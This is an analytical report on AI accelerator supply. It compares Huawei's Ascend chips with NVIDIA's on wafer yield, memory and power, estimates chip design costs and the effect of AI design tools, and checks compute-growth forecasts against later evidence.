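Memory is a bigger obstacle than the older node. With as much HBM per operation as the B200 has, these chips would need about 3.2 billion gigabytes a year, roughly all of the world's supply. NVIDIA's 5.9 million chips of 2026 will carry about 1.7 billion gigabytes if each has 288, and Epoch AI assumes that NVIDIA uses 52% of the world's HBM. The redesigned chips would also need more networking, because it would take about 150 of them to match one rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs.

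### Huawei's chips

Export controls have left Huawei little choice but to try this approach. The United States bars it from TSMC's advanced nodes and keeps the best lithography machines out of China. Huawei therefore depends on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which works with 7-nanometre-class processes. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech for Huawei, Xu (2025) accepted that mainland China will lag in process nodes "for a relatively long time". The company is responding by joining very large numbers of chips into one system.

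Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator has one logic die and 64 gigabytes of memory. The 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, puts two such dies in one package with 128 gigabytes. This doubles the performance of the chip but does not increase the compute from each wafer.

The Ascend 950, which followed in 2026, had more design changes. According to Epoch AI, Huawei shrank each die from about 665 mm² to about 400 mm², probably to improve yield. It also added 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats, which the 910C lacks, and raised the bandwidth of the links between chips by a factor of 2.5. The table compares performance per unit of logic silicon, using 16-bit ratings for every chip except the 950, which is compared with the H100 at 8 bits.

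| Chip | Logic silicon | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents per 1,000 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 826 mm² | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Ascend 910C | 1,330 mm² | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Ascend 950 | 800 mm² | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Redrawn B200, 7 nm (estimate) | 1,600 mm² | 1.1 | 0.69 |
| B200 | 1,600 mm² | 2.27 | 1.42 |

Huawei's chips deliver about 1.5 to 1.7 times as much compute per square millimetre as the A100, which is close to the estimate for a modern 7-nanometre design. So the first part of Dwarkesh Patel's argument holds up fairly well in practice. However, these figures are based on peak ratings, and performance in actual use may be lower. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* reports research suggesting that the 910C reaches 60% of the H100's performance in use, compared with the 76% that the ratings imply.

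Performance per square millimetre rose by only about 10% from the 910C to the 950, and a denser process may account for all of it. SMIC makes the 950 on its N+3 process, which doesn't use extreme-ultraviolet lithography. Shilov (2026), in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*, reports that N+3 packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6 but is slower and less efficient than modern nodes. Huawei also used some of the 950's area for circuits that make it easier to program. The 4-bit format brings a much larger gain because it runs at four times the 16-bit rate. But NVIDIA has 4-bit arithmetic too, and the B300 does about 3.4 times as much of it per square millimetre as the 950, according to Epoch AI's figures.

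Huawei plans to quadruple performance per chip again by the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. Epoch AI expects the next process to raise transistor density by only 20%, so most of the gain will have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. That would make each chip more powerful without adding much compute per wafer. The same is true of LogicFolding, Huawei's plan to stack one logic die on another from 2030. Stacking shortens the wires and saves space in the package, but two stacked dies still take as much wafer area as two separate ones.

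### Larger systems and more electricity

Huawei addresses the communication problem with the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips in one fast network. It fills 16 racks, four of which hold only switches. The Next Platform's *The Separate But Equal AI Realms Of China And The US* puts its performance at more than 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 180 quadrillion for NVIDIA's rack of 72 GB200s. Huawei's system uses about 4.4 times as much logic silicon as NVIDIA's, not counting the switches.

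It also draws about 4.1 times as much power as NVIDIA's rack, or 2.5 times as much per operation, as Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) estimated in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* puts the gap per operation at 2.3 times. The older node probably explains only part of this gap, because the estimate for a redrawn B200 was just 15% more energy per operation. The network adds to the power use because copper cables can't reach across 16 racks, so Huawei needs 6,912 optical transceivers. NVIDIA announced a similar optical system for 256 H100s in 2022, but dropped it because it was expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

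Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is much larger, with up to 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets. Xu said it would have 6.7 times the computing power of the NVIDIA rack planned for the same period. Total computing power doesn't measure how well the chips will work together. In NVIDIA's rack, and in the CloudMatrix 384, every chip can communicate with the others at full speed. According to Epoch AI, Huawei can't maintain full-speed communication across thousands of chips, so traffic between distant chips has to pass through shared links that may be congested. Spreading the experts of a mixture-of-experts model over many chips suits such a network fairly well, because the individual messages are small. But there isn't yet enough evidence from real workloads to show how much of the hardware gap this closes.

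China has the electricity to make this trade. Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that its AI industry was short of silicon, not power, and Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, supports their argument. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the site has 170 megawatts of computing equipment and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the site's capacity at 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

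These figures are indirect. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes how Epoch AI used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units, calculated how much heat they could remove, and inferred the electric power. The estimate for the four densely cooled buildings, three of which were operating, was 286 megawatts, between the capacity of the backup generators (230 megawatts) and that of the substation (304 megawatts). Epoch AI then used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer that this power would supply about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, so the mix of chips is less certain than the power.

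At Horinger, each H100-equivalent takes about 2.1 kilowatts. SemiAnalysis' efficiency ratio of 2.5 implies that a site full of Huawei chips does about 40% as much computing as one with the latest NVIDIA chips and the same power supply. Newer Ascend chips may not be more efficient by this measure. Epoch AI projects that a building for Ascend 950s, due in 2028, will add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 megawatts, or 3.6 kilowatts each. But H100-equivalents don't account for 4-bit arithmetic, one of the 950's main improvements.

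### What poor yield costs

SMIC doesn't publish its yields. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tăng gấp 5 lần sản lượng chip tiên tiến* reports Morgan Stanley's 2025 estimate of about 30% for the 7-nanometre process. Epoch AI, in a worked example, assumes 70% for a phone chip of 137 mm². The two figures are compatible if they refer to different die sizes. A 70% yield on the phone chip implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and at that density a 400 mm² die would yield 35% and a 665 mm² die 18%.

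The next table uses this defect density for SMIC and the 0.09 that TSMC reached on N7. It counts only flawless dies and leaves out packaging losses. Harvesting would raise all the numbers, especially those for large dies.

| Chip | Defects per cm² | Flawless dies per wafer | H100-equivalents per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.26 | 14 | 5 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.09 | 44 | 17 |
| Ascend 950 | 0.26 | 50 | 13 |
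| Ascend 950 | 0.09 | 100 | 25 |
| B200 | 0.10 | 29 | 33 |

A SMIC wafer of 950s gives more than twice as much compute as one of 910Cs would, and nearly all of the gain comes from the 950's smaller dies. If SMIC's wafers had as few defects as TSMC's, compute per wafer would double again, to about three quarters of what B200s give on N5. Much of Huawei's disadvantage per wafer therefore comes from defects. TSMC's original N7 process also did without extreme-ultraviolet lithography, so 7-nanometre chips can be made on older machines without this many defects.

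The origin of the 910C's dies further complicates the comparison. Patel and colleagues reported that every 910B and 910C that outside investigators had obtained contained TSMC dies. Huawei had bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers through another company, Sophgo, in breach of the controls. Those wafers provided 2.9 million dies, so much of Huawei's early output shows what TSMC's older factories could do rather than what SMIC's could.

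### Is Huawei short of wafers or memory?

Estimates of China's advanced capacity differ widely. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) forecast that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. Nikkei put China's output in early 2026 below 20,000 wafers a month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. The bank UBS estimated 30,000 to 50,000 for a much wider range of processes, 28 nanometres and below, which fits Nikkei's figure better. A second Chinese manufacturer, Huali, planned to start 7-nanometre production in 2026, but at only a few thousand wafers a month, according to CNews.

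In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) consider SMIC's 7nm capacity a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and couldn't meet all demand, although most of the surge in demand was for products other than processors.

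For Huawei, memory looks like a tighter limit than wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the company will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. At the SMIC yields in the table, these would take about 9,000 wafers a month, less than half of Nikkei's upper figure. Smaller companies may well be short of wafers, because they have to share what Huawei and the phone makers leave.

Huawei has so far relied on foreign memory. Chinese companies stockpiled 13 million stacks of HBM before American controls took full effect at the end of 2024, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues expected China's own CXMT to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs with unlimited HBM.

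Huawei responded with two versions of the 950. The 950DT is for training and generating text, and its memory runs at 4 terabytes per second. The 950PR has only 1.6 terabytes per second and mainly reads prompts, which needs less bandwidth. Xu described the 950PR's memory as a low-cost form of HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to the ordinary memory used in phones. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 750,000 of the 1.5 million Ascends expected in 2026 will be 950PRs, 430,000 will be 910Cs that use foreign HBM, and 320,000 will be 950DTs. The estimate for smuggled memory is especially speculative. But Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push* also reports that memory shortages could limit the 950DT to the low hundreds of thousands in 2026.

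All these chips would total about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of NVIDIA's output. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of NVIDIA's output. That seems too pessimistic, since on Epoch AI's figures a 26-fold increase would match NVIDIA's 2026 shipments.

### How much of the gap comes from the older node?

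Epoch AI's breakdown of the compute gap between NVIDIA and Huawei helps separate the effect of the node from that of the memory shortage. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM in 2026, NVIDIA would produce nearly 200 times as much compute, because it has 73 times as much usable HBM and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte. Only the factor of 2.7 relates to the logic chips, and it reflects differences in design and silicon per chip as well as the node.

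An owner of old TSMC lines would be better placed than Huawei, with good yields, mature software and a legal way to buy HBM. It would still have to outbid the makers of newer chips for that memory. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 NVIDIA's advantage over Huawei in usable HBM will shrink to 11 times as Chinese production grows, while NVIDIA's advantage in compute per gigabyte will rise to 9 times. Huawei would need far more logic silicon per gigabyte to use its extra memory as well as NVIDIA does, and the supply of SMIC wafers could then become the limit.

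## What does a new design cost, how long does it take, and can AI shorten the work?

To get more compute from the same wafers, a company needs a new design, which for a leading-edge chip costs hundreds of millions of dollars and usually takes more than a year. The cost determines how many wafers must use the design before it pays off, and the design time determines how often a factory can switch to a better one.

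### From architecture to volume production

Architects first divide the die into blocks and give each one a budget for area and data traffic. Engineers then describe the logic in register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which specifies how data moves between small on-chip memories in each clock cycle. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) estimates that companies write only 20 to 30% of a typical modern chip's RTL from scratch and license or reuse the rest.

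Verification, which checks that the logic does what it should, takes up to 70% of the total effort. Engineers feed the simulated chip millions of random but legal inputs and compare the results with a reference model. They also check critical blocks with mathematical proofs, a method that doesn't scale to the whole chip. Most test cases are covered quickly, but the last 10% can take weeks of specially written tests. The team then freezes the RTL, and software turns it into logic gates, places them on the die and wires them together. Engineers repeat these steps until every signal arrives on time and the layout meets the factory's rules, which can fill more than 1,000 pages. Meanwhile, programmers run the unfinished design on emulators, large arrays of reprogrammable chips, so they can write its software before the chip exists.

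The table gives typical times. The two design figures come from software vendors quoted in Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026), the factory times from Wong and colleagues, and the packaging time from Epoch AI.

| Stage | Typical time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | No standard length | Engineers and simulations |
| Logic design and verification | 4–6 months in Synopsys's example | Engineers and computers |
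| Physical layout | Days to weeks for one run of some tools | Computers and engineers |
| Tape-out to first silicon | 8–12 weeks | Factory |
| Testing and fixes | Months if the chip needs a new version | Engineers and factory |
| Production wafers | 3–4 months | Factory |
| Packaging, assembly and final test | 9–12 weeks | Packaging lines and testers |

*Defying Moore* puts the time from RTL to the first tests of a real chip at about 18 months. Manufacturing takes two or three of those months, which leaves about 15 for engineering. More engineers and computers can shorten the engineering time, up to a point.

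AI tools can do little to shorten the time after tape-out. If a company waits for its first chips before it starts production, even a perfect design takes about seven to nine months to get from tape-out to sale. The company can get its first chips several weeks sooner by paying for "hot lots", wafers that skip the factory's queues. It can also start production before it has finished testing, but a serious bug would then ruin all the wafers in progress.

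Wong and colleagues note that the first version of a chip rarely goes into production. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14% of projects reported success with the first chips they manufactured, and 75% were behind schedule. The respondents assessed their own projects, and a vendor sponsored the survey. Engineers can fix a small bug by changing a few wiring layers, but a major fix usually requires a full set of masks, more verification and another manufacturing run.

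Staying on the same node avoids one source of delay. Designers on a new node work with provisional versions of the process design kit, which the manufacturer revises as it learns how its transistors behave. Intel's kit for its 18A process took 22 months to go from version 0.3 to the final version 1.0. A company redesigning an N5 chip has the final kit from the start, along with circuit blocks that already work on the process.

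### What a design costs

The most widely quoted estimate of the cost of designing a 5-nanometre chip is $542 million. The consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) published it in 2018, before such chips were on sale. The Semiconductor Industry Association gives nearly the same figure for 2020 and compares it with about $30 million for a 65-nanometre chip in 2006.

The estimate is probably too high. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* shows that IBS cut its figure for 16- and 14-nanometre chips from about $310 million to $106 million in four years, and its figure for 28 nanometres from $85 million to $51 million. A similar reduction would put a 5-nanometre chip at about $280 million. The original estimates also assumed that companies would design much more from scratch than they do. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* reports that several start-ups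 developed 7-nanometre chips for $50 million to $75 million each, including software.

There is less evidence on design costs at 3 nanometres. The chip supplier VBsemi lists $581 million, which probably comes from IBS, because VBsemi's figure for 2 nanometres is within $1 million of an IBS estimate. Applying the same discount as at 5 nanometres would reduce the 3-nanometre figure to about $300 million.

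Masks are a smaller part of the total, but the company has to pay for them again after every major fix. SemiAnalysis puts a full set at more than $10 million for 7 nanometres and close to $40 million for 3 nanometres. A set for 5 nanometres presumably falls in between.

A chip's software can cost more than its circuits. IBS estimates that a 2-nanometre chip costs $725 million to design, including $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. A redesign that runs its predecessor's programs avoids much of the software cost, while a new architecture may need new compilers and new versions of the most heavily used routines. Even a familiar architecture needs software tuning, so early buyers may have to wait for part of the gain, as they did with the B200.

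### When a redesign pays for itself

Suppose a redesign costs $280 million and raises the performance from each N5 wafer by 20%, with the same number of chips per wafer and the same memory and packaging for each. The number of wafers needed to repay the cost is

*break-even wafers = fixed cost / (0.2 × value of what one old wafer provides)*

The answer depends on how the company values the extra performance. If it counts only the savings on logic wafers, each new wafer saves $3,500, a fifth of the $17,500 price. But the company also needs fewer memory stacks and packages for the same compute, and a wafer's worth of finished B200s (about 19) costs around $122,000 to produce. If wafers are scarce and buyers pay in proportion to performance, the company can earn 20% more from chips that sell for about $486,000 per wafer.

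| How the company values the 20% gain | Value per new wafer | Break-even at $280 million | Break-even at $542 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers saved | $3,500 | 80,000 wafers | 155,000 wafers |
| All components saved | $24,300 | 11,500 wafers | 22,300 wafers |
| Extra accelerator revenue | $97,000 | 2,900 wafers | 5,600 wafers |

Epoch AI's estimates imply that NVIDIA used roughly 270,000 advanced wafers in 2025. At that rate, the company would recover a $280 million design cost in about three and a half months from savings on logic wafers alone, or in about four days from extra revenue. A smaller company spreads the cost over fewer wafers and usually can't charge NVIDIA's prices. If it sold the same chips at a gross margin of 40% instead of 75%, it would need about 6,900 wafers to recover the cost from extra revenue.

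The result is similar at 3 nanometres. If a wafer costs $20,000 and the design costs $300 million, the company needs 75,000 wafers to break even on wafer savings. Recovering the $40 million cost of the masks alone would take 10,000 wafers, so some small improvements wouldn't be worthwhile even if the engineering were free.

These calculations assume that customers get the full 20% in their own programs. If memory bandwidth limits those programs, customers may get less and not pay the full premium. A redesign that reuses its predecessor's software could cost much less than $280 million. If software makes up 43% of the cost, as in the IBS estimate, leaving it out would lower the break-even on wafer savings to about 45,000 wafers.

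For a company as large as NVIDIA, finishing a design sooner is worth far more than the design costs. Getting 20% more performance from 270,000 wafers a year would bring in about $26 billion of extra annual revenue if NVIDIA could sell everything at the same price per unit of performance. Three months of that revenue is more than $6 billion, over 20 times the assumed cost of the design. Wong and colleagues also put the cost of a three-month delay in the billions.

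### Why buyers accept a new chip every year

A company can release a new chip every year even if each design takes longer than that, because it can work on several at once. It also needs buyers who will accept a steady stream of new models. Most buyers are adding new chips to their data centres and keeping the old ones, which still rent for high prices.

A data center that can't get more electricity has another reason to buy the newest chips if they do more work per watt. Switching is also fairly easy if existing programs still run. Buyers might become less willing to upgrade if supply caught up with demand, because each release would then reduce the value of the chips they already owned.

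### AlphaChip and the dispute over its results

Google's AlphaChip is the best-documented case of AI helping to design chips that went into production. It handles macro placement, which means deciding where to put large blocks such as memories. AlphaChip divides the area into a grid and places the blocks one at a time. Conventional software then places clusters of smaller cells and scores the layout. The score, known as the proxy cost, combines wire length, cell density and wiring congestion. AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning to learn placements that score better.

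Google's researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that AlphaChip could produce layouts in under six hours that matched or beat human ones in power, performance and area. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) report in *That Chip Has Sailed* that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in its TPU v5e, 15 in the TPU v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium, and that AlphaChip's lead over human experts grew with each generation.

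Outside researchers doubted that the method was better than older ones. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) compared it with human layouts, a commercial Cadence tool, and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and keeps mostly the helpful ones. An internal Google study had already favoured simulated annealing, but a company committee decided that the study's experiments didn't support its conclusions. Igor Markov, who co-wrote that study, later published a critique that drew on both studies and accused the *Nature* team of questionable research practices.

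Goldie and colleagues replied that Cheng's team hadn't tested AlphaChip properly. They said the team had skipped pre-training, in which the system practises on other chips, and had used a twentieth as many programs to collect experience. It had also stopped training too early and relied on older 45- and 12-nanometre processes. Goldie and colleagues cited a blind test from 2020 in which AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 layouts to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with a few ties. They also noted that *Nature* had investigated the complaints and published an addendum in 2024 instead of a correction.

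Cheng and colleagues addressed most of these objections in a November 2025 version of their study. They started from Google's pre-trained model, trained it for twice as long as Google suggested, used nearly ten times as many data-collecting programs as before and added 7-nanometre designs. Simulated annealing still had the best proxy cost in six of nine cases, and pre-trained AlphaChip had the best in two. AlphaChip gave better timing than simulated annealing in six cases but longer wires in seven cases. Human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of the six cases with large designs.

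The older methods also needed far less computing than AlphaChip. For one 45-nanometre processor, AlphaChip used about 21,500 CPU-hours, simulated annealing used about 900, and Cadence's tool used fewer than three.

Both sides had some stake in the dispute. Goldie and colleagues were defending their own method, Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and Kahng had helped develop one of the methods that AlphaChip claimed to beat. Google's decision to manufacture the layouts is good evidence that they were competitive on its own chips, which outsiders can't test. But Cheng's results are public and repeatable, and they give little reason to think reinforcement learning is generally better than a well-tuned older method.

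Even a clear improvement at this step may not add much compute per wafer. On the 45-nanometre processor, Cadence's layout had 30% less wiring than AlphaChip's, but it used only 3% less power and about 1% less cell area. The way layouts are scored may be part of the problem. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes that a good layout also depends on factors such as power delivery, and favours learning what counts as good from experts' layouts.

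### Is AI worth a process node?

Commercial tools apply AI to more of the physical design. They try many combinations of settings and layouts, using the results of earlier runs to choose what to try next. In Tom's Hardware's *Cadence says its AI-driven chip design tools provide a process node's worth*, Cadence's chief executive, Anirudh Devgan, says its AI tools improve power, performance and area by 5 to 20%, compared with the 15 to 20% he expects from a move to a new node.

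His clearest example is a manufactured chip, the processor in Cadence's Palladium Z3 emulator. Cadence's AI tool cut the chip's power use by 15% compared with the company's own methods without AI, though nobody outside the company measured the reduction.

A power saving doesn't translate directly into more compute per wafer. If power rises with the cube of clock speed, a chip that uses 15% less power can run only about 6% faster within its old power limit. Adding multipliers could increase compute more, but only if the die has room for them. The comparison with a new node is also more accurate for speed than for density, since TSMC's move to N5 raised density by far more than any improvement Devgan claims.

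Some of this gain is already in today's chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, Cadence and Synopsys announced in 2023 and 2024 that customers had completed hundreds of designs with their AI tools. A company that already uses these tools can't count the full 5 to 20% gain again in its next design.

### Agents that write and check circuits

Newer systems use language models as agents that write RTL, run the existing design tools, read the results and try again. Most vendors report how much time the agents save. OpenAI has also published figures for the circuits in Jalapeño, an AI chip it developed with Broadcom. Two start-ups have let agents produce nearly a whole design. Architect Labs announced its accelerator, Redwood, in August 2026, and Kundu's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* describes VerCore, a small processor from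 Verkor.

| System | Reported result | Baseline | Manufactured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence's ChipStack | One round of RTL validation in under a day | Five weeks | Not stated |
| Synopsys's agents | Verified RTL 2 to 5 times as fast | A team effort of four to six months | Not stated |
| Synopsys's agents | RTL validation up to 50 times as fast, with 20% better coverage | Its own tools without agents | Not stated |
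| Synopsys's agents at Fujitsu | RTL writing 10–30% more productive | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI's Jalapeño | Matrix units 10% smaller | Human designs | Taped out |
| Architect Labs' Redwood | 3.4 times the performance per watt | NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano | No, and the result is a projection |
| Verkor's VerCore | A processor layout in 12 hours | None | No, only simulated |

All these figures come from the companies that built or used the systems. The largest speedups are in writing and checking RTL, where an agent works with code and can quickly learn whether a test has passed. Physical layout is harder to speed up because a single tool run can take days and the agent has to balance speed, power and area rather than just pass a test. Synopsys expects its agents to be generally available at the end of 2026, and over 50 customer projects are under way, according to Tom's Hardware's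 *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*. Engineers still have to approve the work at key checkpoints.

Redwood and VerCore show how much of the design process AI agents can now complete, but neither design competes with a large accelerator. Two human architects specified Redwood, and the AI did the rest of the hardware design in under two weeks. Redwood runs on a reprogrammable chip, so its efficiency as a manufactured chip is an estimate. VerCore started from a 219-word specification and is about as fast as an entry-level Intel processor from 2011. Its layout uses an academic model of a 7-nanometre process, not a real factory's design kit.

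Jalapeño is the most relevant example for compute per wafer. OpenAI reports that AI-assisted designs were better than human ones by 56% for a 16-bit multiplier, 21% for a 4-bit dot-product block and 10% for a 32-bit accumulator. The gain was smaller for larger parts of the chip, and the matrix units shrank by only 10%. In the earlier example, where matrix units fill 30% of the die, that reduction would raise peak performance by 11% if the other circuits didn't have to grow, and by 3% if they did. OpenAI hasn't claimed that AI invented the architecture, the source of the largest past gains.

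### How much sooner could a chip arrive?

OpenAI took nine months to get Jalapeño from initial design to tape-out. *Defying Moore* estimates that a typical project spends about 15 months on the engineering. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) reports that AI is cutting design cycles from 18 to 24 months to less than a year. Jalapeño fits that claim, but it was one project with an experienced partner, and nobody knows how long the same team would have needed without AI.

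Faster coding doesn't necessarily shorten a project by the same factor. Wang points out that agents can produce more versions than engineers can review or the available tools can test. If an agent writes both a circuit and its tests, it can misread the specification the same way in both, and the faulty circuit will pass. Even a one-line change can disturb the timing of a whole block, so engineers may have to repeat many physical checks.

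Suppose a project needs 15 months of engineering and eight months from tape-out to sale. If AI doubled the speed of the engineering, the total would fall from 23 months to 15.5, making the whole project about 1.5 times as fast. If AI made the engineering ten times as fast, the total would fall to 9.5 months, making the project about 2.4 times as fast. A bug that required new masks would add another two to three months in the factory. Faster coding can't shorten that delay, but AI could help avoid it by catching more bugs before tape-out.

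## How much do design gains add to the growth of frontier AI compute?

A design gain has to be judged against everything else that raises the supply of compute, which is growing very fast. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The rate was about 6× in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. There are hints of a further slowdown since then, but Epoch AI doesn't find them statistically significant and thinks they may reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

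The compute used to train the largest language models has grown faster still, at about 5× a year since 2020, because developers also use more of the available chips at once and train for longer. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* quotes an older Epoch AI breakdown of this growth for models trained since 2018: 1.7× a year from more chips, 1.5× from longer training runs and 1.4× from faster chips. These multiply to about 3.6×, so they don't account for all of the growth. Only the 1.4× from faster chips involves chip design, and it also includes finer nodes, larger dies and narrower number formats.

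### What a dollar buys

Growth in the compute sold equals growth in spending multiplied by growth in performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. If total compute grows 2.5× a year, spending must grow about 1.7× a year. On a log scale, which turns the product into a sum, performance per dollar accounts for about 44% of the growth (ln 1.49 / ln 2.5) and spending for the rest.

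Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $120 billion of spending in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars, a 1.63× increase. Performance per dollar rose 1.91× if the GB300 is rated on its faster 4-bit arithmetic, or about 1.68× if it is rated at 8 bits. Multiplying the increase in spending by the 8-bit figure gives 2.7×, which matches a separate Epoch AI estimate of the growth in newly installed compute in 2025.

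Performance per dollar can rise faster than performance per wafer. By Epoch AI's figures, a GB200 gives 76% more peak performance per dollar than an H100, but only about 28% more per square millimetre. The remaining factor of 1.37 comes from price, since NVIDIA charges less per square millimetre for Blackwell than for Hopper.

The mix of sellers also affects average performance per dollar. Google's TPU v6e appears to give nearly six times as much performance per dollar as the H100, largely because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its suppliers rather than what an outside customer would pay. If TPUs gain market share, average performance per dollar will rise even without better chip designs.

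A rough estimate of the design contribution can instead start from silicon area. Blackwell arrived in volume about two years after Hopper and delivered 1.15 to 1.28 times the peak performance per square millimetre on nearly the same process. That gain of 7 to 13% a year accounts for about 8 to 13% of the total growth in compute on a logarithmic scale. Without it, compute would have grown 2.2× to 2.3× a year instead of 2.5×. These figures assume a fixed number format, and a buyer who could move from 8 bits to 4 got a much larger gain.

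### The Inference Performance Index

Peak operations per second may be the wrong measure if most chips spend their time running AI agents. Li's Inference Performance Index instead rates each chip model by how many agentic requests it could serve at once. Multiplying each model's score by the number sold, then adding the results, gives the capacity of all AI hardware sold to date.

Each request has a lot of cached context and few new tokens, so a chip performs well if it has plenty of fast memory, good links to neighbouring chips and support for low-precision arithmetic. Adding multipliers alone would help much less.

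Agentic capacity grew 4.6× between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to Li, while peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6×. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* gives a 90% interval of 4.2× to 5.1× for the growth in agentic capacity. Most of the difference between the two growth rates comes from Blackwell. By mid-2026, Blackwell made up 50% of all peak compute but 73% of agentic inference capacity, so a unit of its peak compute supported about 2.7 times as much agentic work as a unit on other chips. Google's TPU v7 provided another 14% of inference capacity, and all other chips, including Hopper, provided the remaining 13%.

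Agentic capacity grew by a factor of 4.6 and peak compute by a factor of 2.6, so agentic capacity per unit of peak compute grew by a factor of 1.77. Much of this growth came on an unchanged process node, but Blackwell's extra HBM and 72-GPU racks account for part of it.

It is also unlikely to recur at the same size. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier. Additions are therefore growing more slowly than total capacity, so growth in the total has to slow too. The step from the H200 to the GB300 multiplied capacity per GPU by 8, and Epoch AI estimates that the next step, to the VR200 (the Rubin GPU in NVIDIA's new rack), will multiply it by about 2.2.

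NVIDIA gives a far larger figure for the same step. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports the company's own measurements with AI coding agents, in which a Rubin rack had up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB300 rack. If lower power use alone explained the gap between this and the 2.2-fold gain per GPU, the Rubin rack would have to use about a fourteenth of the GB300 rack's power, which isn't plausible. The 30-fold figure probably comes from a response speed at which the older rack performs badly, as happened when SemiAnalysis compared Hopper with Blackwell. Different software could also contribute. The 2.2-fold figure is probably the better guide to the growth of total capacity, though it isn't a measured result.

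### The AI 2027 forecast

Dean's *Compute Forecast* is a useful test of how predictable these trends are. It supplements *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that Dean helped write in April 2025. Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow about 2.25× a year until the end of 2027, from 10 million to 100 million H100-equivalents. That rate is roughly the product of 1.35× a year from chip efficiency and 1.65× a year from chip production.

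The efficiency figure extrapolates a historical trend from Epoch AI. Dean checked it against the step from the H100 to Rubin. If Rubin had six times the H100's performance and 2.4 times its silicon, performance per unit of area would be 2.5 times as high after three years, or about 1.35× a year. For the production figure, Dean expected packaging and HBM suppliers to double their raw capacity each year, then divided the growth factor by 1.2 because packages and memory stacks were getting harder to make.

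| | Dean's forecast | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New compute, 2025 compared with 2024 | 2.2× | 2.7× |
| Total stock, growth in 2025 | 2.1× | about 3× |
| TSMC's packaging capacity, yearly growth | about 2×, or 1.65× after allowing for difficulty | 1.7× in 2025, about 2× expected in 2026 |
| Rubin's performance compared with the B200 | 2.4×, at 16 bits | 2.5×, at 4 bits with sparsity |
| Rubin's compute dies compared with the B200's | 1.2× the area | at most about 1.07× |
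| Leading-edge wafers | no shortage before 2028 | N3 short in 2026 |

Dean's forecast has been too low so far. He expected the whole industry to produce 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026, while Epoch AI expects 23 million from NVIDIA alone. Google's chips add another 2 million in just the third quarter, according to Epoch AI.

### Checking the forecast against Rubin

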